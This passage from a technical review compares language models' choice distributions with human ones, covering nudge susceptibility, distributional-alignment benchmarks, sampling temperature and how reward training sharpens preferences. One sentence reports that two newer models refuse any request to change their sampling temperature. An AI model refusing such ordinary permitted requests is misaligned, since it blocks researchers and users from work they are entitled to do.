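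These shares are only just above one half, but that is enough to determine the choice of an agent that follows the majority. Ingendahl and colleagues picked products that people liked about equally. If each pair really was evenly matched, most people chose whichever product received the nudge, and a majority-follower would choose it every time. The rise from 50 to 98 percent would then be within the majority benchmark.

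The answer changes if a pair was not evenly matched. If 65 percent of people preferred one brand of coffee, a nudge worth 8 to 12 points would bring the other brand only to between 43 and 47 percent, and the majority-follower would still choose the first brand. To calculate the benchmark properly, we would therefore need the human choices for each product, with the nudge pointing each way.

Low choice noise could produce the same result even if the model doesn't copy people. If two cartons of milk differ only in their customer ratings, an agent with a slight preference for higher ratings and little noise in its choices will buy the better-rated carton almost every time.

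One result departs from the human majority. Most people kept the preselected product, so an agent that followed the majority would have kept it too. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept it 84 percent of the time without extended reasoning, but 48 percent of the time with it.

### When other differences disappear

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models choose between pairs of similar products on a shopping website. Some products carried an extra line of text, such as one calling the product a best seller or an expert's top pick. Thirty people made 50 choices each from the same pairs.

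The added text made people 9.9 percentage points more likely to choose a product, and Claude Sonnet 4 37.2 points more likely. But on these pairs of products, the text affected nine of the 17 models less than it affected people. The largest effects came from other pairs, matched on customer rating and price, on which the researchers did not test people.

| Effect of the added text (percentage points) | Original pairs | Same rating | Same rating and price |
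|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| People | 9.9 | not tested | not tested |

o3 seems to choose with strong priorities and little noise. On the original pairs, a higher rating made it 77.6 points more likely to choose a product, while a lower price added only 15.2. Once the ratings were equal, the effect of price rose to 83.3 points. Once the prices were equal too, the added text had its largest effect. People might also respond more to the text if the products differed in nothing else, so the fair comparison for o3 is between 7.7 and 9.9, which gives no sign that it is easier to persuade.

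For Claude Sonnet 4, the answer depends on how divided people were about each pair. An agent that always picks the majority's choice would show an effect of about 50 points if support for the products was spread evenly between 40 and 60 percent before the nudge, but only about 10 points if it was spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. The human data can't show how divided people were, because they include only about one choice for each of the 1,500 combinations of product pair, text and placement.

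The people and the models also had different tasks. People could choose by their own tastes, which differ and partly cancel out, whereas the models were shopping for a user they knew nothing about. When the researchers told six of the models that the user didn't trust experts, the effect of expert recommendations almost disappeared. Some of the models' apparent susceptibility may therefore come from having little other information to base a choice on.

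The effects of order are harder to explain by saying that the model follows the majority. GPT-4.1 Nano was 88.8 points more likely to choose a product if it saw that product first, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was 35.4 points less likely to. For people, the effect was 4 points in favour of the first product, too small to distinguish from zero. Following the majority probably wouldn't turn such a small effect into one of 88.8 points, and it doesn't explain why Claude's effect ran in the opposite direction.

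### Rigid choice without a reason to prefer

Choices between familiar options reveal only the ratio of a decider's preferences to its noise. Researchers can learn more if they control the rewards and the decider has to discover each option's value from them. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, did this with a two-armed bandit, a game where the player repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown chances of paying out. DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 searched for gold by choosing between Planet X and Planet Y. Each model played 200 games of 100 rounds under every combination of payouts and sampling settings.

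In one version, both planets paid out 25 percent of the time, so there was no reason to prefer either. In an earlier human experiment with equal payouts, people chose X 49 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 18 points between people. In one of the settings with a temperature of 1, DeepSeek chose X 50 percent of the time on average, but with a standard deviation of 45 points between games. The largest possible standard deviation is 50 points, which would require every game to stay on one planet throughout.

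Averaging across games hides the difference, because games stuck on planet X cancel out games stuck on planet Y. At a temperature of 0, the models chose the same planet in at least 80 of the 100 rounds in 90 to 97 percent of their games, depending on the model. The human figures describe how individual people played, so averaging over people with different preferences can't explain why the models look more rigid.

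To find out what produced this rigidity, Wang and colleagues fitted a learning model with two parts. After each round, the value V of the chosen planet changes according to

new V = old V + A × (reward − old V),

where A is the learning rate. The chance of choosing Y in the next round is

P(Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ(V_Y − V_X))),

where τ (tau) is large when there is little choice noise. It plays the same role as 1/σ in a random utility model. A player could stick to one planet because a few lucky rounds quickly gave it a high value, which would require a high A, or because even a small difference in value settles the choice, which would require a high τ. With equal payouts, the fitted learning rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.22, while τ was almost exactly 5. The fit therefore points to low noise and not to strong preferences.

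However, 5 was the highest value of τ that the researchers allowed. Suppose a win counts as 1, and a player has learned that X is worth 0.25 but still values Y at 0. With τ at 5, the player stays on X about 78 percent of the time. Yet at a temperature of 0, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 moved to the other planet after only 3 percent of their losses. Either their choices were less noisy than the fit could show, or they tended to repeat their last choice whatever it was worth, a habit these equations leave out. Wang and colleagues interpret the result as real determinism but suggest adding this habit to later versions of the model.

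They did not report the same parameters for people, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*. They compared five models with people on three psychological tests, with 120 people per test. In one of these, the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from four decks and have to learn which ones pay best in the long run. All five models made less noisy choices than people and reacted more strongly to the size of wins and losses. Both differences would make their choices look more extreme.

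The models in this study had higher learning rates than people, but these rates can't be compared directly with the low rates in the bandit games because Li and colleagues used a different equation. In their equation, a high rate means relying more on accumulated past outcomes. Slow updating in the bandit games would have a similar effect.

In another of the tests, the Cambridge Gambling Task, a coin is hidden in one of ten boxes and the player bets on the colour of the box. With six red boxes and four blue ones, always betting on red wins 60 percent of the time, while betting on red in only 60 percent of rounds wins 52 percent (0.6² + 0.4²). All five models bet on the likelier colour almost every time, more reliably than people did. In the fit, only o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had significantly less choice noise than people, but all five models acted as if likely outcomes were likelier than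 they were. For GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, exaggerated odds may therefore explain the consistent bets better than low noise does.

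## Benchmarks that compare whole distributions of answers

Always betting on the more likely colour wins more often than betting on each colour in proportion to its probability, and the same is true of predicting people's choices. Suppose 70 of 100 people would save the younger patient and the other 30 would save the older one. If a model always guesses "younger" for a person picked at random, it is right 70 percent of the time. If it guesses "younger" 70 percent of the time and "older" 30 percent of the time, it is right only 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

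Yet the second strategy reproduces the population's split exactly, so its total variation distance from the people's answers is 0, compared with 0.30 for the first strategy. A deterministic model can therefore be the best possible predictor of individuals and still score badly on distributional alignment.

*Posterior Twins* (2026), a paper on simulating human behaviour for business decisions, reports both kinds of score for this reason. A company that wants to know which option will be most popular needs only the most common answer, while one setting prices or forecasting demand needs the whole distribution. Most benchmarks in this section score how well a model matches the distribution, so a model that follows the majority loses marks even when it predicts individuals well.

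### Distances between two sets of answers

Total variation distance works for any number of options. It equals the share of one set of answers that would have to move to other options to make the two sets identical. The next table uses an example from *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025). In it, people and a model say how much they trust doctors and nurses. The last two rows add an agent that always gives the most common human answer and one that spreads its answers evenly across the options.

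| | A lot | Some | Not much | Not at all | Total variation distance | Wasserstein score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25% | 50% | 10% | 15% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Model | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Always "some" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Evenly spread | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.88 |

Total variation distance ignores the order of the options, so mistaking "a lot" for "some" counts the same as mistaking it for "not at all". The Wasserstein distance also counts how many steps the answers have to move. We calculate it by comparing running totals. The model and the people differ by 0.35 on "a lot", by 0.05 on "a lot" and "some" together, and by 0.15 on the first three answers together, for a total of 0.55. Researchers often divide this by the largest possible number of steps, here 3, and subtract the result from 1, which gives the score of 0.82.

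A score of 0.82 is lower than the 0.88 that the evenly spread answers get, even though those answers contain no information about what people think. We need such a baseline to judge whether a score on this scale is high.

The choice of distance also affects how heavily a benchmark penalises determinism. Against a 70/30 population, the majority-follower's total variation distance is 0.30, which is 1.5 times the coin toss's 0.20. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, another common measure, compares each set of answers with the average of the two. On this measure, the majority-follower scores about 0.17, more than five times the coin toss's 0.03. The related Kullback-Leibler divergence can be infinite if even one person gives an answer that a deterministic model never gives.

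Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, among other measures, to compare models with surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. The models were fairly close to public opinion on broad social issues but far from it on religion. A model that always sided with the majority would also be further from public opinion on whichever topic divided people more, so the distances alone don't show that the models disagree with most people about religion. In separate tests, the team found that models rated negative statements about some religious communities as more plausible than positive ones, which is better evidence of bias.

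### SimBench and the uniform guess

The largest of these benchmarks has a baseline built into its score. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, personality tests, choices between gambles and Moral Machine dilemmas, and tested 45 models on them. They gave each model a short description of a population and had it predict how that population's answers would divide. The score for a question is

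S = 100 × (1 − TVD(people, model) / TVD(people, uniform)),

where TVD is the total variation distance and "uniform" is a guess that gives every option the same share. A perfect match scores 100, and a model that does no better than the uniform guess scores 0.

On a question with two options, a majority-follower scores above 0 only when the majority exceeds 75 percent. If a share m of people choose the majority option, the majority-follower is 1 − m away from the distribution of people's answers, and the uniform guess is m − ½ away. These distances are equal when m is 75 percent.

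| Majority | Majority-follower's distance | Uniform guess's distance | Majority-follower's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.10 | −300 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.20 | −50 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 75 |

With four options, the threshold is at most 62.5 percent, because the uniform guess gives the most popular answer only a quarter of the total.

When people split evenly, the formula divides by zero. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the uniform guess's average distance over the whole dataset. If half the questions split people 60/40 and the other half 90/10, this average is 0.25. The majority-follower then scores −60 on the first half and +60 on the second, for an average of 0. The threshold is still 75 percent, but it now applies to the average majority.

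The highest score was 40.8, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its average distance from people's answers was 0.191, compared with 0.348 for the uniform guess. Most of the models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. These models date from early 2025 or before, so we can infer little about current ones from the ranking. A model can also score below zero while favouring the answers most people choose. An agent that agreed with the majority on every question would score −50 if every question split people 70/30.

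Hu and colleagues considered a baseline that always gives the most common human answer, but chose the uniform guess because it requires no knowledge of people. Having both would help here. If a model usually gave the most common answer and scored about the same as the first baseline on a set of questions, its distance from people would come mainly from the fact that its answers vary too little.

A score of 100 may also be impossible to reach. The gambles in SimBench come from a dataset with an average of only 17 human answers per question. If 70 percent of a population prefers one gamble, the share in a sample of 17 people will typically be off by about 9 percentage points. A model that predicted the true share for every such question would therefore score about 57.

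*Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring how far apart two groups of people are. Its score is

100 × (reference distance − model's distance) / (reference distance − human distance),

where the human distance is how far another human sample of the same size would typically be from the observed answers. A model scores 100 when it is as close to them as that second sample would be.

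### Where people agree and where they divide

SimBench also compares 13 models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Hu and colleagues grouped the questions by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when answers are spread evenly over the options. Where people mostly agreed, instruction tuning raised scores by up to 40 points. The gain shrank almost linearly as disagreement grew (correlation −0.94) and reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, above which tuning lowered scores.

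On a question with two options, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24, which is almost exactly where a majority-follower stops doing better than a uniform guess. With four options, the majority-follower's threshold of 62.5 percent corresponds to an entropy of 0.77 if the other three answers are equally popular. Many of the untuned models scored only slightly better than the uniform guess, so replacing them with majority-followers would have produced a similar pattern. But the tuned models didn't put everything on one answer, so this can only be part of the explanation.

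Hu and colleagues used two regressions to separate the effects of tuning. The first found that tuning lowered the entropy of a model's predictions by 0.11. The second found that, among models with the same tuning status, an increase in entropy from 0 to 1, its full range, was associated with a score 15.6 points higher. Multiplying the unrounded figures gives a loss of 1.74 points from less varied predictions. Tuning's other effects, which the team attributes mainly to better instruction-following, added 6.46 points, for a net gain of 4.72.

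But Hu and colleagues measured the two groups differently, reading the untuned models' answers from their token probabilities and asking the tuned models to state percentages. When they read the token probabilities of tuned models, the scores were much lower, often far below zero. Some of the 6.46 points may therefore come from asking for percentages, and the loss from sharper answers might have been much larger if they had used token probabilities throughout.

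### Three ways to get a distribution from a model

One way to measure a model's distribution of answers is to read the probabilities it gives to the answer letters, such as A and B, before it writes one. A second is to collect many answers and count them. If the model replies with a single letter and the temperature is 1, each letter's share of the answers approaches its token probability as the number of answers grows. A third is to ask the model what percentage of a group would choose each option.

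Meister and colleagues tested these methods with a biased coin. They told models how often the coin should land heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The token probabilities were often far from the stated odds. The models did much better when they wrote out 30 flips in a row or gave the percentages. Writing 30 flips in one reply is an unusual form of repeated sampling, because the model can balance later flips against earlier ones.

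The same thing happened when GPT-4 predicted how groups of people would answer questions about politics, values and books.

| Method | GPT-4's average distance from people |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.550 |
| Token probabilities, flattened by temperature | 0.273 |
| 30 answers in one reply | 0.278 |
| Stated percentages | 0.229 |
| Uniform guess (for comparison) | 0.363 |

Flattening the token probabilities halved GPT-4's distance without changing its ranking of the answers, so most of the original distance came from its confidence. For Llama 3 70B, flattening reduced the distance only from 0.495 to 0.469, so excess confidence explains much less of that model's distance.

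People also find the task hard. When Meister and colleagues asked people to estimate the percentages for two of the three sets of questions, the estimates were off by 0.250 on average, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages.

Estimating a distribution from only a few answers adds sampling error. Meister and colleagues calculate that 30 random draws from the true human distribution would be 0.115 away from it on average. Kambhatla and colleagues collected only five answers per question. Even if a model matched a 70/30 population perfectly, the distribution of five of its answers would be about 0.17 away from the population's on average.

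Meister and colleagues also report the distance for an agent that always picks the group's most common answer. This is the comparison we most want, but their figure of about 0.71 looks too high. The agent's distance is 1 minus the share of people who give the most common answer, so 0.71 would mean that only 29 percent of people gave that answer on average. On a question with four options, the uniform guess would then be at most 0.12 away from the group's distribution, far less than the 0.363 they report. If they forgot to halve the sum of the differences, the correct figure for the agent would be about 0.36, and always picking the most common answer would be about as good as the uniform guess.

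### What a model says about people and what it answers

The percentages a model states usually come closest to human opinion, but they may not describe the model's own answers. In *Speak vs. Know*, three models predicted how people would answer the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. On 37 percent of the questions, the option a model gave the largest percentage wasn't the one with the highest token probability.

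The stated percentages matched the spread of human opinion more closely, with average alignment scores of 0.84 to 0.88 on the Wasserstein scale, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for the token probabilities. The two methods were about as good as each other at identifying the most common human answer. On a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.81 with stated percentages and 0.80 with token probabilities, while Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.79 and 0.81. The advantage of stated percentages therefore came almost entirely from their spread.

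Across six models and three other sets of questions, normalised entropy averaged 0.75 for people's answers, 0.32 for the models' token probabilities and 0.85 for their stated percentages. The token probabilities were therefore much more concentrated on a few answers than people's responses were, and the stated percentages were spread slightly too evenly.

*Speak vs. Know* proposes a weighted average of the token probabilities and the stated percentages. Suppose a model has a 0.95 probability of choosing the younger patient, but its stated percentage for that choice is only 40. With a weight of 0.3 on the token probability, the average is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.40, or about 57 percent. This makes the younger patient the most likely answer again, with a much less lopsided split than 95 to 5. With weights fitted to each model and dataset, the average agreed with the model's own top answer 95.6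 percent of the time, up from 71.6 percent for the stated percentages, but its distance from people's answers also rose, from 0.288 to 0.338.

This average better summarizes the model's knowledge and behavior together, but it doesn't change the behavior. When asked about the two patients, the model would still recommend saving the younger one 95 percent of the time. To find out whether a model is more decided than people, we need its token probabilities or its repeated answers. Its stated percentages are useful for other purposes, such as forecasting survey results.

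Even for forecasting, different models can give very different percentages. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked models how likely various travellers were to fly to each of 300 American airports. Each model's top destinations soon stabilised when the team repeated the question. But Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters disagreed widely, with Jensen-Shannon divergences of 0.36 to 0.50 between them. These were larger than the effects of changing the prompt. The study had no human answers to compare with, so it can't show which model was closest to real travellers.

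### Why Mongolia scored so well

A model that states nearly even percentages will be close to any population whose opinions are nearly even. Suppose one country splits 50/50 on a question and another 80/20. A model that states 55/45 is 0.05 away from the first country and 0.25 from the second. If the same model always chooses the second country's majority option when it answers for itself, it is 0.50 away from the first country and 0.20 from the second. It is now closer to the second country, although it favours the same option both times.

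Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) met this problem in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* when they compared models' stated percentages with the World Values Survey. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.86. Scores for Mongolia were surprisingly high, and the paper suggests that models might have learned about the country indirectly, for example from regional media.

In *Speak vs. Know*, the same three researchers instead attributed Mongolia's high score to its evenly spread opinions. When they replaced OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct's stated percentages with the weighted average, Mongolia fell from second place to tenth. Across six models, it fell an average of 11.3 places, more than any of the other 65 countries and regions.

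They also checked whether the scores correlated with the models' knowledge of each country's everyday culture. The weighted average gave the strongest correlation in 7 of 12 comparisons, but this is weak support because the test covered only 11 countries. SimBench is less vulnerable to the problem because it scores every model relative to a uniform guess, so a model that gave nearly even percentages everywhere would score close to zero.

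### Correcting the percentages with human data

If a model favours the right answers but is too confident, a sample of human answers can help correct it. Kambhatla and colleagues did this with 15 models and 92 survey questions about health, politics and values. They fitted a regression to predict human percentages from the corresponding model percentages. They then used it to adjust the model's percentages on new questions, and rescaled the results to add up to 100.

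With a majority-follower, the regression has only two input values, 1 for the option the agent picks and 0 for the other. If the human majorities are spread evenly between 50 and 90 percent, the regression replaces 1 with 0.70, the average majority, and 0 with 0.30. The agent's average distance from people falls from 0.30 to 0.10, half the distance of the uniform guess, although the agent still favours the option it picked on each question.

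In the experiment, calibration improved the match in 94.8 percent of the settings and raised the alignment score by an average of 16.3 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Human data for one to ten questions could be enough to calibrate. The improvement was largest where the team had counted repeated answers. When the prompt didn't describe a group, the five main models averaged 64 with repeated answers and 80 with stated percentages before calibration, and about 85 with either method afterwards.

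But the regression can also raise a score by discarding the model's output. Of these models' 15 calibrated scores on the World Values Survey with this prompt, nine were exactly 80.3, and those nine came from four different models and all three methods of getting a distribution. Most likely, the regression found no useful information in the models' percentages and gave every option the same share. Calibration also made the match worse for some social groups. The results come from a small number of topics, because the team set aside only a tenth of the questions for testing.

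*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) retrained a model on the percentages of people who gave each answer, instead of adjusting the model's output. The experiment used Llama-3.2 1B, a very small model, and questions about American public opinion.

| Version of the model | Average Wasserstein distance from people |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
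| Retrained, on questions it hadn't seen | 0.13 |
| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |

Choosing a single temperature achieved more than half of the improvement that retraining did. Jo chose the temperatures in the last row by looking at the human answers to each question, so that row shows the most that changing the temperature could achieve. Even so, half of the original distance remained. Changing the temperature can't correct a model that ranks the answers wrongly, and it can't always produce the right distribution when there are more than two options.

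How well the retraining carried over to other topics depended on how closely they were related to the training topics. Retraining on answers from the game show *Family Feud* also removed much of the model's ability to write creatively.

A model's answers can vary as much as people's and still be distributed differently. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions* (2026) compared simulated and real answers to 22 questions. The average variance was 0.10 for people and 0.06 for the original model, and retraining on earlier human answers raised the model's variance to 0.09. But a statistical test found differences between the simulated and human distributions on at least 21 of the 22 questions after retraining, compared with 20 before. Such a test can detect small differences when the samples are large, but the result shows that the variance improved much more than the overall match.

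Restoring the spread of answers also changes standardised effects. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained a model called Chiron partly on artificial respondents whose answers matched the averages and standard deviations of published experiments. In tests on new experiments, Chiron's standardised effects differed from the human ones by 0.22 on average, compared with 1.25 to 3.90 for leading general-purpose models. Chiron's more varied answers would produce some of this improvement even if its averages shifted as much as the other models' did.

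A model can also match a population's distribution without behaving like anyone in it. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes a test that asks the same question twice and compares how often people and models repeat their answers. In this test, models often answered too consistently. But a model that drew each answer at random from a population's 70/30 split would match the population perfectly and still be too inconsistent. It would change its answer 42 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for people who repeated a conjoint task.

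## What sampling temperature and training do to the spread of answers

Training changes a model's probabilities, and sampling temperature changes how the software draws from them. A model may give the same answer every time because its probabilities heavily favor that answer, because a low temperature makes the most likely tokens even likelier to be drawn, or for both reasons.

### How temperature changes a split

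Suppose a model gives option k the probability pₖ. Sampling at temperature T replaces that with

new pₖ = pₖ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T),

where the sum runs over all the options, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. With two options, this is the same as dividing the log-odds by T. As T approaches 0, the log-odds grow without limit and the likelier option gets all of the probability. As T grows, the log-odds shrink towards zero and the split approaches 50/50.

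Suppose 70 percent of people would save the younger patient, and a model chooses that patient 98 percent of the time. The log-odds are 0.847 for the people and 3.892 for the model, so matching the people requires a temperature of 3.892/0.847, or 4.6. On a second question that also splits people 70/30, the model chooses the younger patient 99.9 percent of the time. Its log-odds are 6.907, so matching the people requires a temperature of 8.2.

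| Temperature | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 98% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 88% | 97% |
| 4.6 | 70% | 82% |
| 8.2 | 62% | 70% |

No single temperature works for two questions if the model is equally confident about both but they divide people differently. If the model puts 98 percent on the majority answer to each, it would need a temperature of 9.6 to match a 60/40 split and 1.8 to match a 90/10 split.

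Temperature also can't change which option is most likely. If the model chose the older patient 98 percent of the time, its total variation distance from the people would be 0.68. Raising the temperature would move the model toward an even split, where the distance would be 0.20, but not past it.

These calculations apply the temperature to only two answers, but the software ordinarily applies it to every token the model could write. Suppose the model gives the two patients 99.9 percent of the probability between them and spreads the other 0.1 percent evenly over 50,000 irrelevant tokens. At a temperature of 1, 999 answers in 1,000 name one of the patients. At 4.6, only about one in 750 does. An even spread is the worst case, but *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) also found that higher temperatures produced more invalid answers, even as they made simulated survey answers more varied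 and closer to people's. It settled on 0.9 as a compromise. Researchers who can read the token probabilities can avoid the problem by applying the formula only to the listed answers.

Changing the temperature hardly affects some models. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) gave people and three models a word and asked for an associated one. People scored 38.4 on its measure of variety.

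| Model | Variety at temperature 1 | Variety at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 14.5 | 33.8 |
| Llama | 6.8 | 27.5 |
| Qwen | 1.4 | 2.6 |

A slightly higher temperature would probably make Mistral's answers as varied as people's, but Qwen would need a far higher one. The models with the least varied answers also tended to give the associations most typical of people, as a model that follows the majority would.

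### Many draws from one model

At a temperature of 4.6, a hundred answers to the first question would look like the survey of a hundred people. But the variation in the answers would come from randomness in the model's choices, while the variation in the survey may come mostly from disagreement between people.

Asking about a second, similar pair of patients would show the difference. People with settled views would favour the same side both times, whereas a model that draws each answer separately from a 70/30 split would switch sides in 42 of 100 runs.

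*Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a study of how people and a model interpret words such as "only", draws the same distinction. The model gave identical ratings in every condition that used "only", even at a temperature of 1. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) had two models answer 500 times as someone with one fixed demographic profile, and used the variation among those answers to measure sampling noise alone.

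Adding noise can make a simulation worse at reproducing how a person's answers relate to each other. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, gave three models a real person's answers to one psychological questionnaire and had them complete a different questionnaire as that person. They did this with 40 people for each pair of questionnaires and calculated the correlation between the real scores on the first and the simulated scores on the second. They compared this with the correlation between the two questionnaires among 2,058 real people. The next table gives the average gap between the two correlations over six pairs of questionnaires.

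| Model | Default temperature | Gap at the default | 0.2 higher | 0.4 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

Every increase in temperature made the models match people less closely. Random noise would have this effect if it weakened the link between a person's real answers and the simulated ones. Lee and Wang didn't try temperatures below the defaults, so we don't know whether those would have done better.

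### Temperature in simulated surveys

Many researchers take a model's most probable answer as its survey response, which amounts to a temperature of 0. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) tested this practice in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*. They used models including GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 to predict the average answers of people in ten countries to 35 World Values Survey questions. Lowering the temperature below 1 made the predictions worse with every type of prompt they tried.

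Suppose a question has answers from 1 to 4, and a model gives them probabilities of 80, 15, 4 and 1 percent. The average answer is 1.26. At a temperature of 0, the model always answers 1, so the average falls to 1.00. If the original probabilities were close to people's, the lower temperature discards useful information about the less likely answers. Raising the temperature to 2 moves the average to 1.69, closer to the middle of the scale, because it spreads the probabilities more evenly.

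Abels and colleagues therefore add a second factor to the formula,

new pₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × e^(βrₖ),

where rₖ is the number attached to answer k. For each T, they choose the β that keeps the average answer where it was. When they set T using other questions, the corrected answers varied about as much as people's did. This method can't help with a choice between two patients, though. With only two options, the average determines the split, so keeping the average means leaving the split unchanged.

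Doudkin found that temperature made almost no difference. In one experiment, 500 simulated Americans ticked which of 13 life events, such as getting married or visiting an emergency room, had happened to them. The table shows the average gap between the simulated and real percentages when the models ticked the boxes directly.

| Model | Gap at temperature 0.2 | Gap at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
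| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 points | 8.8 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.7 points | 11.2 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 11.8 points | 11.8 points |

Changing the temperature moved the gap by about half a point at most. When Doudkin repeated the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 and identical settings, the gap changed by about a full point, so the effects of temperature were within the noise. Doudkin has a commercial interest in simulated panels, but the paper's main results are evidence against the usual way of validating them.

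Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 multiplies the log-odds by five. A model that would tick a box 70 percent of the time at temperature 1 would tick it 98.6 percent of the time at 0.2, but a model already at 98 percent would rise by only 2 points. The small effects in the experiment therefore suggest that most of the probabilities were already close to 0 or 100 percent, although larger changes in opposite directions could also have cancelled out. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) likewise found that the averages and standard deviations of simulated answers hardly changed across three temperatures, although individual simulated respondents' answers changed more.

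Two newer models in Doudkin's study, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, rejected any request to change the temperature from its default, so an experimenter can't test whether temperature matters for them.

### Why reward training sharpens a split

A common way to train a chatbot is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. Training then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

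Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, in which the share of people who prefer one answer to another is the logistic function of the difference between the answers' scores. If 70 percent prefer saving the younger patient, that answer scores 0.847 higher than the other. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that a chatbot trained only to earn the highest average score would always give the higher-scoring answer. Between two options, it would therefore always choose the one most people prefer, even if they split 51/49.

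With more than two options, the highest-scoring answer may not be the one most people prefer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites earlier work showing that a reward model trained on comparisons from people with different priorities in effect carries out a Borda count. In the example with five voters and four candidates, three voters prefer the male Republican to the female Republican, but she has the higher Borda score, 10 to his 9. A model trained on those voters' comparisons would always choose her, while one that followed the majority would choose him.

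In practice, developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, partly so that the chatbot doesn't exploit flaws in the reward model. Let p be the starting model's probability of saving the younger patient, q the trained model's probability, and d the difference in scores. Training then maximises

q × d − β [ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ],

where β is the weight of the penalty. The expression in square brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the trained model from the starting model. At the maximum, a small change in q makes no difference, so the derivative is zero:

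d − β [ ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p)) ] = 0.

Rearranging gives

log-odds of q = log-odds of p + d/β.

Training therefore adds the human preference, divided by the penalty weight β, to the model's existing preference. If the starting model and the people who compared answers both split 70/30 in favor of the younger patient, a β of 1 gives log-odds of 0.847 + 0.847, or a split of 84/16. With a β of 0.1, the log-odds are 0.847 + 8.47, and the model chooses the younger patient more than 99.9 percent of the time. The next table shows how often the trained model saves the younger patient when people always split 70/30.

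| Starting model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% younger | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 70% younger | 84% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 30% younger | 50% | 70% | over 99.9% |
| 1% younger | 2% | 5% | 98% |

At a penalty weight of 1, the trained model matches people if it started with no preference. If it started with the same preference as people, training adds that preference a second time.

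Researchers disagree about how much protection the penalty gives. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability, and concludes that the model can't become deterministic. That is true mathematically, but in the second row of the table, with β at 0.1, the older patient's remaining probability is about 1 in 11,000, so someone who asked the question a hundred times would probably never see that answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to the goal of maximising the average reward, whose effect the penalty only limits. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that common outcomes get smaller rewards.

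The formula assumes that training runs until it reaches the optimum. Developers often stop earlier, so a real model may end up less extreme than the table suggests. Adjusting the temperature also reverses less of the change in real models than the formula implies. If the starting model agreed with people on every question, training with β at 0.1 would multiply all the log-odds by 11, and a temperature of 11 would restore every split. But when Jo applied the best single temperature to a small model, it removed only about a quarter of the model's distance from public opinion.

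### Preference collapse and a penalty that avoids it

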